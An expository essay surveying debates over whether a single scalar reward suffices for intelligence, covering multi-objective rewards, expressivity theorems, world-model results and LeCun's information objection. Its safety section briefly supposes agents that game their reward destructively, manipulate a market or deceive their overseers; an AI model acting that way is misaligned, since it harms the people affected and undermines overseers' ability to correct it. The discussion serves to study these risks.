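A family that cannot stand a very low score on either measure will choose the moderate robot, but no weighted sum of the two scores ranks that robot first. If cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the thorough robot gets 10w and the idle one gets 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, while the moderate robot always gets 4.

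This limit applies to weighted sums, but a scalar reward does not have to be a weighted sum. The designer could set the day's reward equal to the lower of the two scores, which gives 4 to the moderate robot and 0 to the others. Someone would then have to keep track of both totals until the end of the day.

Vamplew and colleagues give a stronger example, lexicographic preferences, which put one objective absolutely first. A robot that put safety first in this way would consider speed only to break ties between equally safe options. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a scalar can still represent this ordering, because 11 times safety plus speed always ranks the safer option higher. If safety can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, no scalar can represent it.

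Their argument about adaptation also applies to ordinary preferences. A robot that receives a reward of 7 cannot tell from that number whether it earned 5 for cleanliness and 2 for quiet or the reverse. If the family has a baby and starts to care more about quiet, the robot has to learn again from new rewards. A robot that received both numbers could have learned good policies for many different weightings and could switch almost at once. Silver and colleagues describe learning with several objectives as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues correctly answer that, mathematically, a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry.

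### The biological and safety arguments

Vamplew and colleagues cite animals as evidence that intelligence uses many rewards. They accept that evolution optimises only for reproductive fitness, but say that the animals it produces pursue food, water, social contact, sex and the avoidance of pain. Even salt involves several signals, which come from taste receptors, sensations during eating and detectors in the blood. Some objectives also work on different timescales, since pain requires an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days.

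Vamplew and colleagues reject dopamine as a candidate for the brain's single reward because it signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Sutton likewise told AIhub that dopamine corresponds to the error in the value estimate, which is the bracketed term in the bootstrapping rule. Vamplew and colleagues accept that one brain region may convert different rewards into something like a common currency, but stress that the exchange rate varies, with food worth more to an animal when it is hungry.

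A changing exchange rate is compatible with a scalar reward. A designer can give an agent a reward of 5 for food when it is hungry and 1 when it is full, because hunger is part of the agent's situation. The songbird is harder to explain this way, since two parts of its brain seem to receive different signals about the same song. If Byrnes's account is correct, it supports the claim that brains do not learn from one reward signal, but it does not rule out an intelligent machine that does.

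Vamplew and colleagues also consider whether an agent with one external reward could develop several internal ones, much as evolution produced animals with many drives. They agree that this is conceivable but argue that designers would find it more practical to build in several objectives from the start. That may be good engineering advice, but it no longer contradicts the claim that a single criterion of success could be enough.

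Their remaining argument is about safety. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. Glukhov makes the same point about the kitchen robot, which could keep the room clean forever by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. In a milder case, an agent that trades electricity for a household might find that bluffing or manipulating the market earns the most reward.

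Vamplew and colleagues think separate objectives would help people notice and correct such behaviour. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that tracks these objectives separately could detect that it is uncertain which trade-off people want, and ask someone or shut down. Byrnes similarly proposes that the part of an AI that talks to people should have its own reward for honest communication, so that the AI's other goals do not influence what it says.

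These are reasons not to build an agent around one simple reward, but they don't cast doubt on whether such an agent would be capable. The paperclip story is frightening only if the agent is capable. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a scalar reward would be undesirable even if it were sufficient. They also concede that using several objectives would not guarantee control over a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers.

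### Which goals a reward can express

Mathematicians can say more precisely what a single number leaves out. The previous section described a task with a red and a blue button in each of two rooms, where a designer could solve the problem by letting acceptable behaviours earn different returns. That solution fails in another version from Abel and colleagues, in which the agent may press red then blue or blue then red, but not the same colour twice.

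Suppose the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current room and button. Write R₁ and B₁ for the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and R₂ and B₂ for the discounted rewards in the second. The acceptable behaviours earn R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + R₂. The unacceptable ones earn R₁ + R₂ and B₁ + B₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, R₁ + B₁ + R₂ + B₂, so no Markov reward can make both acceptable behaviours earn more than both unacceptable ones.

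In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever it chooses. A reward that depends only on the agent's position and current move cannot express this, because the right move depends on its earlier moves.

Such tasks are not extremely rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours for each of many small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every case, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. But random sets of behaviours are probably a poor sample of people's goals.

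The button task becomes easy if the agent's situation includes the colour it pressed first. The designer can then give +1 for pressing the other colour in the second room. The reward is still a single number, so the obstacle was the missing memory.

The theorem by Bowling and colleagues, which the previous section introduced, makes this more general. Their first four axioms apply to preferences over histories and over gambles between histories. One is the ban on circular preferences, and the other three are:

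- Completeness requires a ranking or a tie between any two options.
- Independence requires that if A is better than B, it stays better when both carry the same chance of turning into C.
- Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these four axioms have a utility function, which assigns a number to each history and ranks gambles by their average utility. A designer can always turn this function into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the total utility. This works for any trade-off between objectives that satisfies the axioms, including the family's preference for the moderate robot. But the reward may depend on everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues warn that a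 system with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

The fifth axiom removes this dependence on the past. With it, the utility of a history has a simple form:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is the first event, h is everything after it, r(t) is a reward that depends only on that event, and γ(t) is its discount factor. The first event can weaken the agent's preferences about what follows, but it cannot reverse them. The button task breaks this rule, because pressing blue second is better if the first press was red and worse if it was blue.

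Some goals break one of the first four axioms instead. A strict safety-first rule violates continuity, since no gain in speed could make up for even a tiny chance of a less safe outcome. Goals with a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants fast trips but allows an average of at most 10 units of energy per booking. The fast route uses 12 units and the slow route uses 8, so the company must choose the slow one. If customers cancel half of all bookings, and cancelled bookings use no energy, the fast route averages 6 units and the company prefers it. Adding the same chance of cancellation to both options has reversed the preference.

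Such cases fall outside Bowling and colleagues' notion of a goal. A critic could reply that the axioms are too strict, since sensible companies set average budgets all the time. The theorem cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows exactly what each side has to defend. Researchers can also give up the assumption that reward expresses every goal and keep the rest of reinforcement learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists that assumption as one of three "dogmas" researchers should abandon, but still calls reinforcement learning a good candidate for a complete science of intelligent agents.

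### Why limits on goals do not settle where abilities come from

No Markov reward can express the button task when the situation includes only the room. But the task requires the agent to remember one earlier event, and the agent also needs that kind of memory to earn the ordinary exit reward in the maze. So even when no Markov reward can express a goal, an agent can need the same ability to earn other rewards.

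The theorems also leave out learning. Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside how reward affects the learning process and ask only which behaviours would score highest. Their one learning experiment suggests that this effect matters. On a small grid with a goal and a fire, they compared the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, with one that an algorithm had designed from a list of acceptable policies. The agent found a good policy faster with the designed reward, but some of this apparent skill came from whoever wrote the list. Abel and colleagues say the faster learning is to be expected given how much knowledge the list contained.

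Vamplew and colleagues' best objection is about adapting to a new goal, because this is the only ability in the debate that clearly depends on what the reward contains. Silver and colleagues would answer that even one reward requires flexibility in a varied world. A self-driving taxi rewarded with passengers' tips has to learn that some people want speed and others want a smooth ride, even though its reward is a single number. But if its owners replaced the tips with a reward for saving energy, the taxi would need to have learned how much energy each trip used from its observations, because the old rewards didn't contain that information.

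## Whether earning high reward requires a world model

An agent that could switch between enough different goals, as the taxi had to, might need to know how everything in its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a version of this idea in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their theorem is some of the best formal support for the demand claim, because it shows that a certain kind of success is impossible without knowledge. But it applies to agents that are good at many goals, while the 2021 paper is about agents with one reward.

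In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. On the other side, people often cite the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970) as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator follows a deterministic policy, meaning one that involves no chance. That policy could be to take the same action in every situation, which requires no model of the system.

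### Goals, depth and failure rate

The 2025 theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. For this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. Anyone with accurate estimates could simulate the environment.

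The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A sub-goal might be to reach the door and push it, or to be on the other side of the door at the next step. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

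The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 is at least 90% as likely as the best possible agent to achieve any given goal up to depth n. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, this agent achieves it at least 54% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic, but nothing else about how the agent works or was trained.

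### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

Suppose the maze has a fixed layout and a faulty lock. When the agent pushes the door while holding the key, the door opens with probability P and then locks itself again. An observer who does not know P can work it out by giving the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- step left first, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most k times
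- step right first, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than k times

The agent cannot influence the lock, so it can only use its first step to choose the likelier alternative. It should almost certainly step right if k is 0, and it has to step left if k is 50. The observer tries every k in between and notes where the agent switches. The best possible agent switches at the median number of openings, which is always within one of 50P, so dividing the switching point by 50 estimates P.

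If P is 0.5, the chance of at most 24 openings is about 44% and the chance of more than 24 is about 56%. At k = 25 these figures swap. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can choose the less likely alternative only if it is at least 90% as likely as the other, and 44% is about 80% of 56%. The agent therefore has to switch at exactly k = 25, which makes the observer's estimate exactly 0.5. The observer can recover a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

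Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result. With the first step, 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. For any depth above 1, Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is the square root of 0.5/90, or about 0.075. This guarantees that the observer's estimate lies between 0.425 and 0.575. The guarantee is looser than the exact answer in the example because the formula also has to cover cases that are much less convenient.

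Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate. The same guarantee holds at depth 901 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, so even a fairly poor agent must contain an accurate model if it maintains that failure rate on very long goals. The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If the lock opened one time in a hundred, the bound at depth 101 and failure rate 0.1 would be about 0.015, larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the door as one that never opens.

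The theorem's goals are bets on transition probabilities, which makes the result less surprising. An agent that bets well on how often a lock opens more or less has to know how often it opens. But ordinary competence also involves bets. The maintenance robot, for example, should attempt the repair only if its chance of success is higher than its chance of finding an engineer. The proof needs only a small set of goals for each probability, and Richens and colleagues expect other sets of simple tasks to work too.

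### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate theorem about myopic agents, which try only to bring about a particular state at the next step. They showed that an observer cannot put any limits on a transition probability by watching such an agent, even a perfect one.

The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, and the probability of any particular outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. A perfect myopic agent's choices show that no other action was more likely to succeed. But the agent could make the same choice whether its action worked 90% of the time or 20%, because it never has to compare one uncertain step with a long series of others.

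### Extracting a model from real choices

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average errors were:

| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
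|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The models extracted from agents with more experience were more accurate, as the theorem would suggest. Deeper goals also improved accuracy, but the improvement beyond depth 50 was small, probably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had not learned. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

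However, the designers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but it does not test whether an agent without a built-in model would form one.

### Agents that act at random, see only part of the world or have uneven abilities

Real agents often choose actions partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to such agents with failure rates below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. For the faulty lock, with 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

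Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals an agent has to be good at. The either-or goal about the lock, written out in full, lists every possible order of successes and failures in 50 attempts, which is more than a quadrillion sequences. Cifuentes showed that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as a choice between opening the lock three times in a row and failing five times in a row.

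The extension to agents that see only part of the world is harder to interpret. The proof works even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to hidden states, so the agent still needs to know the odds to choose its first step. After that, it can achieve these goals by wandering at random until it has pushed the door often enough, and it may never find out that it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were about observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Penalizing the agent for taking a long time might also make the result false.

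*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using bets about what the agent will observe, such as whether it will see an open door after pushing. The paper also requires good performance only on average, so an agent can fail badly at a few bets. Suppose the door has an 80% chance of opening. If an agent makes the wrong bet 4% of the time, its success rate is 3% lower than the best possible, so a small shortfall implies that wrong bets are rare. If the chance is close to 50%, wrong bets barely lower the success rate, and the agent needs to know very little.

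Single bets show only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. An agent would make the same bet whether the door had a 60% or a 90% chance of opening. To recover the probability, an observer has to let the agent choose between betting on the door and entering lotteries with various known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses correctly, Nayebi's bound implies a typical error of at most 0.05.

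Nayebi's theorem about memory is perhaps the clearest support for the demand claim. Suppose the agent is at the door and cannot see whether it holds the key. The door opens 90% of the time with the key and 10% of the time without it. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must make the same bet on whether the door will open, so it wins half of its bets on average when it could have won 90%. An agent that does much better must have an internal state that depends on whether it picked up the key.

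This argument works only if both cases occur and the best bet differs between them. An agent that nearly always has the key can do well by always betting that the door will open. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent is good at every goal. They prove that if a deterministic agent ignores its history and is less than optimal, no failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every depth. This can happen because small shortfalls compound. An agent that achieves a sub-goal with 99% of the best possible probability would achieve 230 independent repetitions of it with less than 10% of the best possible probability. The result doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which needs a failure rate to hold only up to a fixed depth, but it makes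 guarantees for very deep goals hard to obtain.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on the lock, its choices reveal how the lock works, however little it knows about the rest of the maze. This gives a tighter guarantee for small failure rates and moderate depths. In one comparison at n = 100, the bound on the error fell from 5.31% to 0.67%. However, the person running the certification must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it.

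They also tested the method in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. These agents, like those in the 2025 experiment, planned with a model the researchers had built in. The result suggests that a capable agent needs accurate knowledge of the few steps its success depends on and can be badly wrong about everything else.

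### One reward instead of many goals

The demand claim concerns an agent that maximises one reward, which may require knowing very little. Suppose an agent in a corridor of five squares earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the rightmost square. The floor is slippery, so each move succeeds with some probability and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. "Always go right" is the best policy whether moves succeed 90% of the time or 20%. The agent doesn't need to know that probability, remember anything or even see which square it is on. An observer who already knows what "right" does can't tell from the agent's choices how slippery the floor is.

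Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much an observer can learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for one reward. The observer starts by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. If there are n states and m actions, an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that depends on the state and is not the same everywhere, and for all the usual ways of adding up reward over time.

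The proof relies on symmetry. There are mⁿ possible policies, since the agent chooses one of m actions in each of n states. If one policy is best in some environment, swapping the effects of the actions produces another environment where a different policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, with ties rare enough to ignore. Learning which policy is best leaves only 1/mⁿ of the possible environments, so it provides n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

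For five squares and two actions, that is 5 bits. The apparent conflict with the corridor example comes from a difference in what the observer knows beforehand. An observer who doesn't know what the two actions do learns something from the fact that "right" is best on all five squares, while one who already knows the corridor's layout learns nothing from it.

Even the full amount of information in the policy is small compared with what a world model contains. An unknown environment of this size has 40 independent transition probabilities, so the policy carries an eighth of a bit for each. With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the policy carries about 46 bits for 1,900 independent probabilities, or about a fortieth of a bit for each. An optimal policy for one reward reveals a smaller share of the world model as the environment grows.

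The result is the same for easy and difficult rewards, and it applies even to an agent that cares only about the next step, as long as it might start in any state. That agent's choices carry information about which actions are better, but they don't limit any single transition probability. A count of bits therefore doesn't measure how well anyone could predict the environment. Harwood and colleagues also leave for future work policies that are good but not optimal, while the demand claim is usually about high reward, not the highest possible.

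### Can a rich environment turn one reward into many goals?

A five-square corridor is a simple environment. Silver and colleagues argue that in a complex world, a single reward gives an agent many subgoals. If so, an agent with one reward might face much the same tests as an agent with many goals.

A slightly richer task shows how this could work. Suppose the agent gets +1 for reaching an exit, with a discount factor of 0.95. It can take a safe path, whose length it can see and which changes between episodes, or cross a plank. The plank takes it to the exit in one step half of the time and otherwise ends the episode with no reward, so crossing is worth 0.5. A safe path is worth 0.513 if it takes 14 steps and 0.488 if it takes 15, so the best agent starts to use the plank when the safe path reaches 15 steps. An observer who sees where the agent switches can infer that the plank's chance of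 holding is between 0.488 and 0.513, as they could from a series of bets, even though the reward never changed.

Richens and Everitt proved a more general result of this kind in 2024. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition. If an agent can keep one outcome under control despite many disturbances, it must know what affects that outcome, what affects those causes, and so on back through the chain. This result is closer to the 2021 claim than the theorem about many goals is, because the agent has a single objective and the variety comes from the environment. The result guarantees knowledge only of things that affect the objective, so the agent could still ignore the pattern on the floor tiles.

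Richens and colleagues suggest that nature may provide enough variety to make a world model necessary. An animal that has to choose correctly between two routes the first time, because a mistake could kill it, faces something like the either-or goals in their proof. Ordinary navigation could then create the need for a world model, even without complicated social life or an unpredictable food supply. This is speculative, since nobody has shown that animals face enough of these choices to meet the theorem's conditions.

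Some experimental evidence supports the idea that varied environments demand more from an agent. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) describes simulated agents that learned to jump, crouch and turn when trained with a simple reward on many kinds of terrain. The reward did not specify any of these skills, though the researchers did not claim that variety would always be enough to produce such skills. Jumping over a hurdle may require only a quick reaction to what the agent senses, so the experiment is better evidence that agents learn new skills than that they learn world models.

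The reply about rich environments is plausible, but an agent can be wrong about a lot and still earn high reward. Suppose the plank holds 50% of the time, but the agent thinks it holds 60% of the time. The agent will switch to the plank too soon, when the safe path is only 11 steps long. If every path length from 1 to 30 is equally common, it will still collect about 99% of the best possible return, because the mistake changes its choice for only four of the thirty lengths, and the two options have fairly similar values at those lengths. A rich environment can therefore require an agent to know roughly how the important things work without requiring an accurate model of everything.

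### Information in a policy and a model used for planning

The theorems are about what an observer could work out from an agent's choices. Suppose someone who knows the lock's true probability writes a table of the correct first step for each of the 51 values of k. An agent that looks up its answers in the table passes the test perfectly, and an observer can calculate the probability from its choices. The table therefore contains information about the consequences of pushing the door, but the agent never predicts an opening or compares two courses of action. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

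A table quickly becomes impractical as the number of goals grows, so a compact agent that handles a huge variety of them probably has to calculate some of its answers. This is a reasonable argument for planning, but it depends on limits to memory and computation that the theorems don't include. Alignment researchers use the name "agent-like structure problem" for the harder question of whether a system that reliably steers the world towards a few outcomes must contain both a world model and a search process. A commenter on *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* suggested a black hole as a possible counterexample, because it pulls distant matter into a small region without modelling or planning. The theorems exclude black holes, which can't pursue a different goal when given one, but they don't establish that a capable agent searches. Researchers have to look inside trained networks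 to find that out, and anyone who uses these theorems to predict learned optimizers needs a further argument that an agent with a world model also uses it to search.

An agent's failures are also hard to interpret. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could know its environment well but plan badly, so its choices would make it seem to know less than it does.

The theorems apply equally to an agent trained on reward, an agent trained on prediction and a program written by hand, so they don't show how an agent acquires its knowledge. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods. The first conclusion is right if it means that any sufficiently general agent ends up with the information in a world model. But an agent with no built-in model could pick up that information while learning to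 achieve its goals. Whether a separate model or a prediction loss would speed this up depends on how much the agent can learn from each training signal, which the theorems don't measure.

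## Whether reward carries enough information to teach

The best-known objection to the reward-is-enough hypothesis is that an agent can learn too little from each reward. A reward is one number, and in many tasks it is almost always zero, while a camera image contains thousands of numbers. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that a system must therefore get most of its knowledge from predicting what it observes.

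### LeCun's objection

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, responds directly to the 2021 paper. He first notes that in most reinforcement learning the environment computes the reward, so the agent doesn't have the formula and can learn an action's reward only by trying it. If the maze agent had a formula for its distance to the exit and a model of how its moves change its position, it could calculate which moves would help. Without them, it has to estimate the direction of improvement from many attempts.

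His next premise is that reward, a single number, gives a learner very little information per attempt. A system that learns only from reward therefore needs a huge number of trials, even for fairly simple tasks. A self-driving car might need thousands of trials to learn that taking a turn too fast makes it skid. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours because they already know enough physics to expect the skid.

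An agent with a world model could learn much faster, but it first has to learn that model from some signal. If the signal is reward, it again carries too little information. If the agent learns the model by predicting observations, prediction trains most of the system's parameters and reward plays a fairly minor role. LeCun prefers the second option and concludes that reward is not enough.

Yann LeCun had been making a similar point since 2016 by comparing intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). In 2019 he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised". The size of each part represents how much information that type of learning provides, and prediction can offer millions of bits per sample.

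Researchers at DeepMind replied with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, meaning that an agent can have many reward signals. Pieter Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley, used the picture in a 2017 talk and gave Hindsight Experience Replay as an example of how to get more reward signals. The method treats whatever the agent achieved as if it had been the goal. If the maze agent ends up in a dead end, the method counts the episode as a successful attempt to reach it, so even failures produce a reward. The extra information comes from observing where the agent ended up. The method therefore shows that reinforcement learning can use the information in observations, which is compatible with LeCun's view that most of the information is there.

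LeCun's advice has since become more drastic. LeCun (2024) complained in *Objective-Driven AI* that reinforcement learning "requires insane amounts of trials". By April 2026, he was telling researchers in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) to abandon it in favour of model-predictive control, in which a system uses a world model to search for actions that achieve its goal. He would keep reinforcement learning for correcting the world model or the critic, the component that estimates future costs, when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome.

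LeCun's own design is closer to the 2021 paper than this suggests. One module computes a single number for the system's "discomfort", and the system acts to keep that number low on average. The number is in effect a reward with its sign reversed, although the agent calculates it internally instead of receiving it from the environment. The design therefore comes close to satisfying the final-criterion reading of "enough", on which reward only has to measure success. LeCun objects to the sole-signal reading, on which nothing else trains the agent.

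### How many bits an episode supplies

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When one answer is much more likely, the answer is less informative on average. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the outcome of an episode supplies, on average,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Suppose an agent that moves at random solves the key-and-door maze once in 1,000 episodes. The table shows how the information changes as it improves.

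| Success rate | Bits per episode | Episodes per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 88 |

A beginner learns almost nothing from a failure, because it was nearly certain to fail anyway. The rare success supplies about ten bits. If the agent can reach the exit on any move from the 20th to the 200th, the timing of the success has 181 possibilities and adds at most 7.5 bits. But successes occur only once in 1,000 episodes, so timing raises the average by less than 0.008 bits per episode.

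Suppose the agent sees the maze as colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. With 8 bits per pixel for each of the three colours, an image holds 98,304 bits, and an episode of 200 steps supplies almost 20 million. That is about 1.7 billion times as many bits as a beginner gets from the outcome.

This ratio is misleading because most of the pixels are redundant. Suppose the walls never move, the key is always in one of 16 places and the door in one of 8, giving 128 possible layouts. A predictor that had learned the rules and was given the agent's moves could then work out every image in the episode from just 7 more bits. Other pixels may be unpredictable and useless. If 1,000 of them flickered at random between black and white, they would add 200,000 unpredictable bits per episode that would not help the agent find the exit.

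LeCun agrees that raw detail is a poor thing to learn. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that nobody can predict a video pixel by pixel, and that a system should predict an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable details. Yet in his 2026 lecture he compares raw quantities of data. He estimates that a four-year-old has received 110 trillion bytes through the optic nerves, slightly more than the 90 trillion bytes of text in a typical language model's training data. This shows that observations are plentiful, but by his own argument a learner should discard much of what they contain.

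The comparison also needs an estimate of how much the agent has to learn. If the maze never changes, one success is enough, because its ten bits single out a sequence of moves that the agent can repeat. If the key and door move, the network has to learn to recognise them in images, and there is no good estimate of how many bits that takes. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites earlier work showing that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so a network with a million parameters could hold about 2 million bits. At the beginner's rate, outcomes would take about 175 million episodes to supply that many. However, a good solution to the maze might use only a tiny fraction of the network's capacity.

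### Learning before and after the first reward

Under the simplest rule for learning from reward, a failed episode leaves the weights unchanged, whatever the agent saw. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 episodes change nothing. Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve the problem. If the baseline wrongly predicts a return of 0.2, each failure makes the agent's moves slightly less likely. But every failure falls short of the baseline by the same amount, so these changes cancel out on average, and they stop once the baseline falls to zero.

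Bootstrapping, which updates each value from the estimate for the next situation, does much better once the agent has found some reward. Suppose the agent has learned that standing on the key's square with the key in hand is worth 0.60, because the exit is 11 moves away. In a later episode it picks up the key by a new route and then runs out of time. The return is zero, so the agent learns nothing under the simplest rule. Bootstrapping raises the value of the previous square from 0 to 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. The 0.60 came from earlier rewards, but the agent learned by observation that this move leads to the key.

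Bootstrapping is a serious problem for the bit-counting argument. An agent that learns from bootstrapped values fits the sole-signal reading, since it trains only on reward and estimates of future reward. Yet each step can teach it something about how the environment works, so the number of bits in the final outcome doesn't limit what it learns.

The advantage disappears if the agent has never found any reward and all its values start at zero. The update is then 0 + 0.95 × 0 − 0 = 0 on every step, and the agent can cross the maze thousands of times without changing any value.

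Neural networks start with random weights, so their first estimates are usually not exactly zero. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, showed that this makes a difference. Imagine two rooms with two squares each and no reward anywhere. At each step, the agent lands on a random square in the same room with probability 0.9 and on a random square in the other room with probability 0.1. The network's initial estimates are 0.9 and 0.1 for the two squares in the left room, and 0.4 and 0.2 for the two in the right.

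After every square has been updated once, both left-hand squares have a value of 0.456 and both right-hand squares have a value of 0.304. The values now group the squares by room, although the agent has earned no reward. This information soon fades, and after 50 updates all four values are about 0.03 and differ by less than a millionth. An agent that waited for complete returns would not learn even this much, because its guesses would all shrink towards zero by the same proportion, unaffected by the neighbouring squares.

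### The authors' reply

Silver and colleagues anticipated the objection under the heading "Is the reward signal too impoverished?" They point out that many agents learn to associate future reward with features of their observations, and that the resulting value estimates provide "rich secondary signals" for further learning. The example with the key shows they are right, provided the agent sometimes finds a reward.

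Early in training, these secondary signals are only as accurate as the network's guesses. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, found that agents tend to memorise instead of learning general patterns because their early prediction targets have little structure. The 2021 paper also says that when a stream of experience is long or infinite, learning is impossible without intermediate feedback. The maze agent gets no feedback within an episode, so it can learn only because episodes are short enough for it to reach the exit by luck.

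The rest of the reply is that an agent can predict its observations, or features of them, and use the predictions to plan, and that it may also learn quickly by watching other agents. This gives up the sole-signal reading. In the maze, such an agent might learn almost everything it knows about keys and doors from a prediction loss, as LeCun recommends. Silver and colleagues can still say that reward is enough on the final-criterion reading, but the number of bits in the reward matters much less if the agent can learn mostly from other signals.

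LeCun still disagrees with Silver and colleagues about what to build. He wants designers to make prediction the main form of training, while they leave it to the agent's designers, or to the agent itself, to find out whether prediction helps. Experiments are needed to determine how much prediction losses add.

### What happens to a network that rarely sees reward

A long period without reward may harm a value network's features as well as waste time. The network's last layer multiplies these features, which summarise the situation, by a set of weights. If every return is zero, the network can predict accurately by setting those weights close to zero. The size of each change to the features depends on the same weights, so the features then almost stop changing. Lyle and Rowland also analysed a network that makes many value predictions from the same features while its last-layer weights stay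 fixed. In that network, the features themselves shrink towards zero without reward.

In either case, the network may become unable to tell situations apart. An extreme version is called representation collapse. A maze agent with a collapsed representation would have much the same features with and without the key, so even if it reached the exit by luck, it would have trouble learning why.

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this effect in Atari games. They measured feature rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which a network's features vary across situations. They tested three kinds of agent, with three runs of each agent on each game, and estimated the rank from 5,000 game situations at a time. Feature rank was higher in *Pong*, where points come often, than in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where reward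 is very sparse. It fell consistently over training only in the sparse-reward games, and some agents' representations collapsed.

They also looked at games in which Rainbow, a strong agent of the time, played worse than people. Agents with low feature rank scored less than half the human average, while those with high rank tended to do better. This is only a correlation, and success could be what keeps the features varied. A run on a sparse version of *Pong* is more suggestive, because the agent's representation collapsed and the agent learned to play only after the representation recovered. But a high feature rank was not enough for success.

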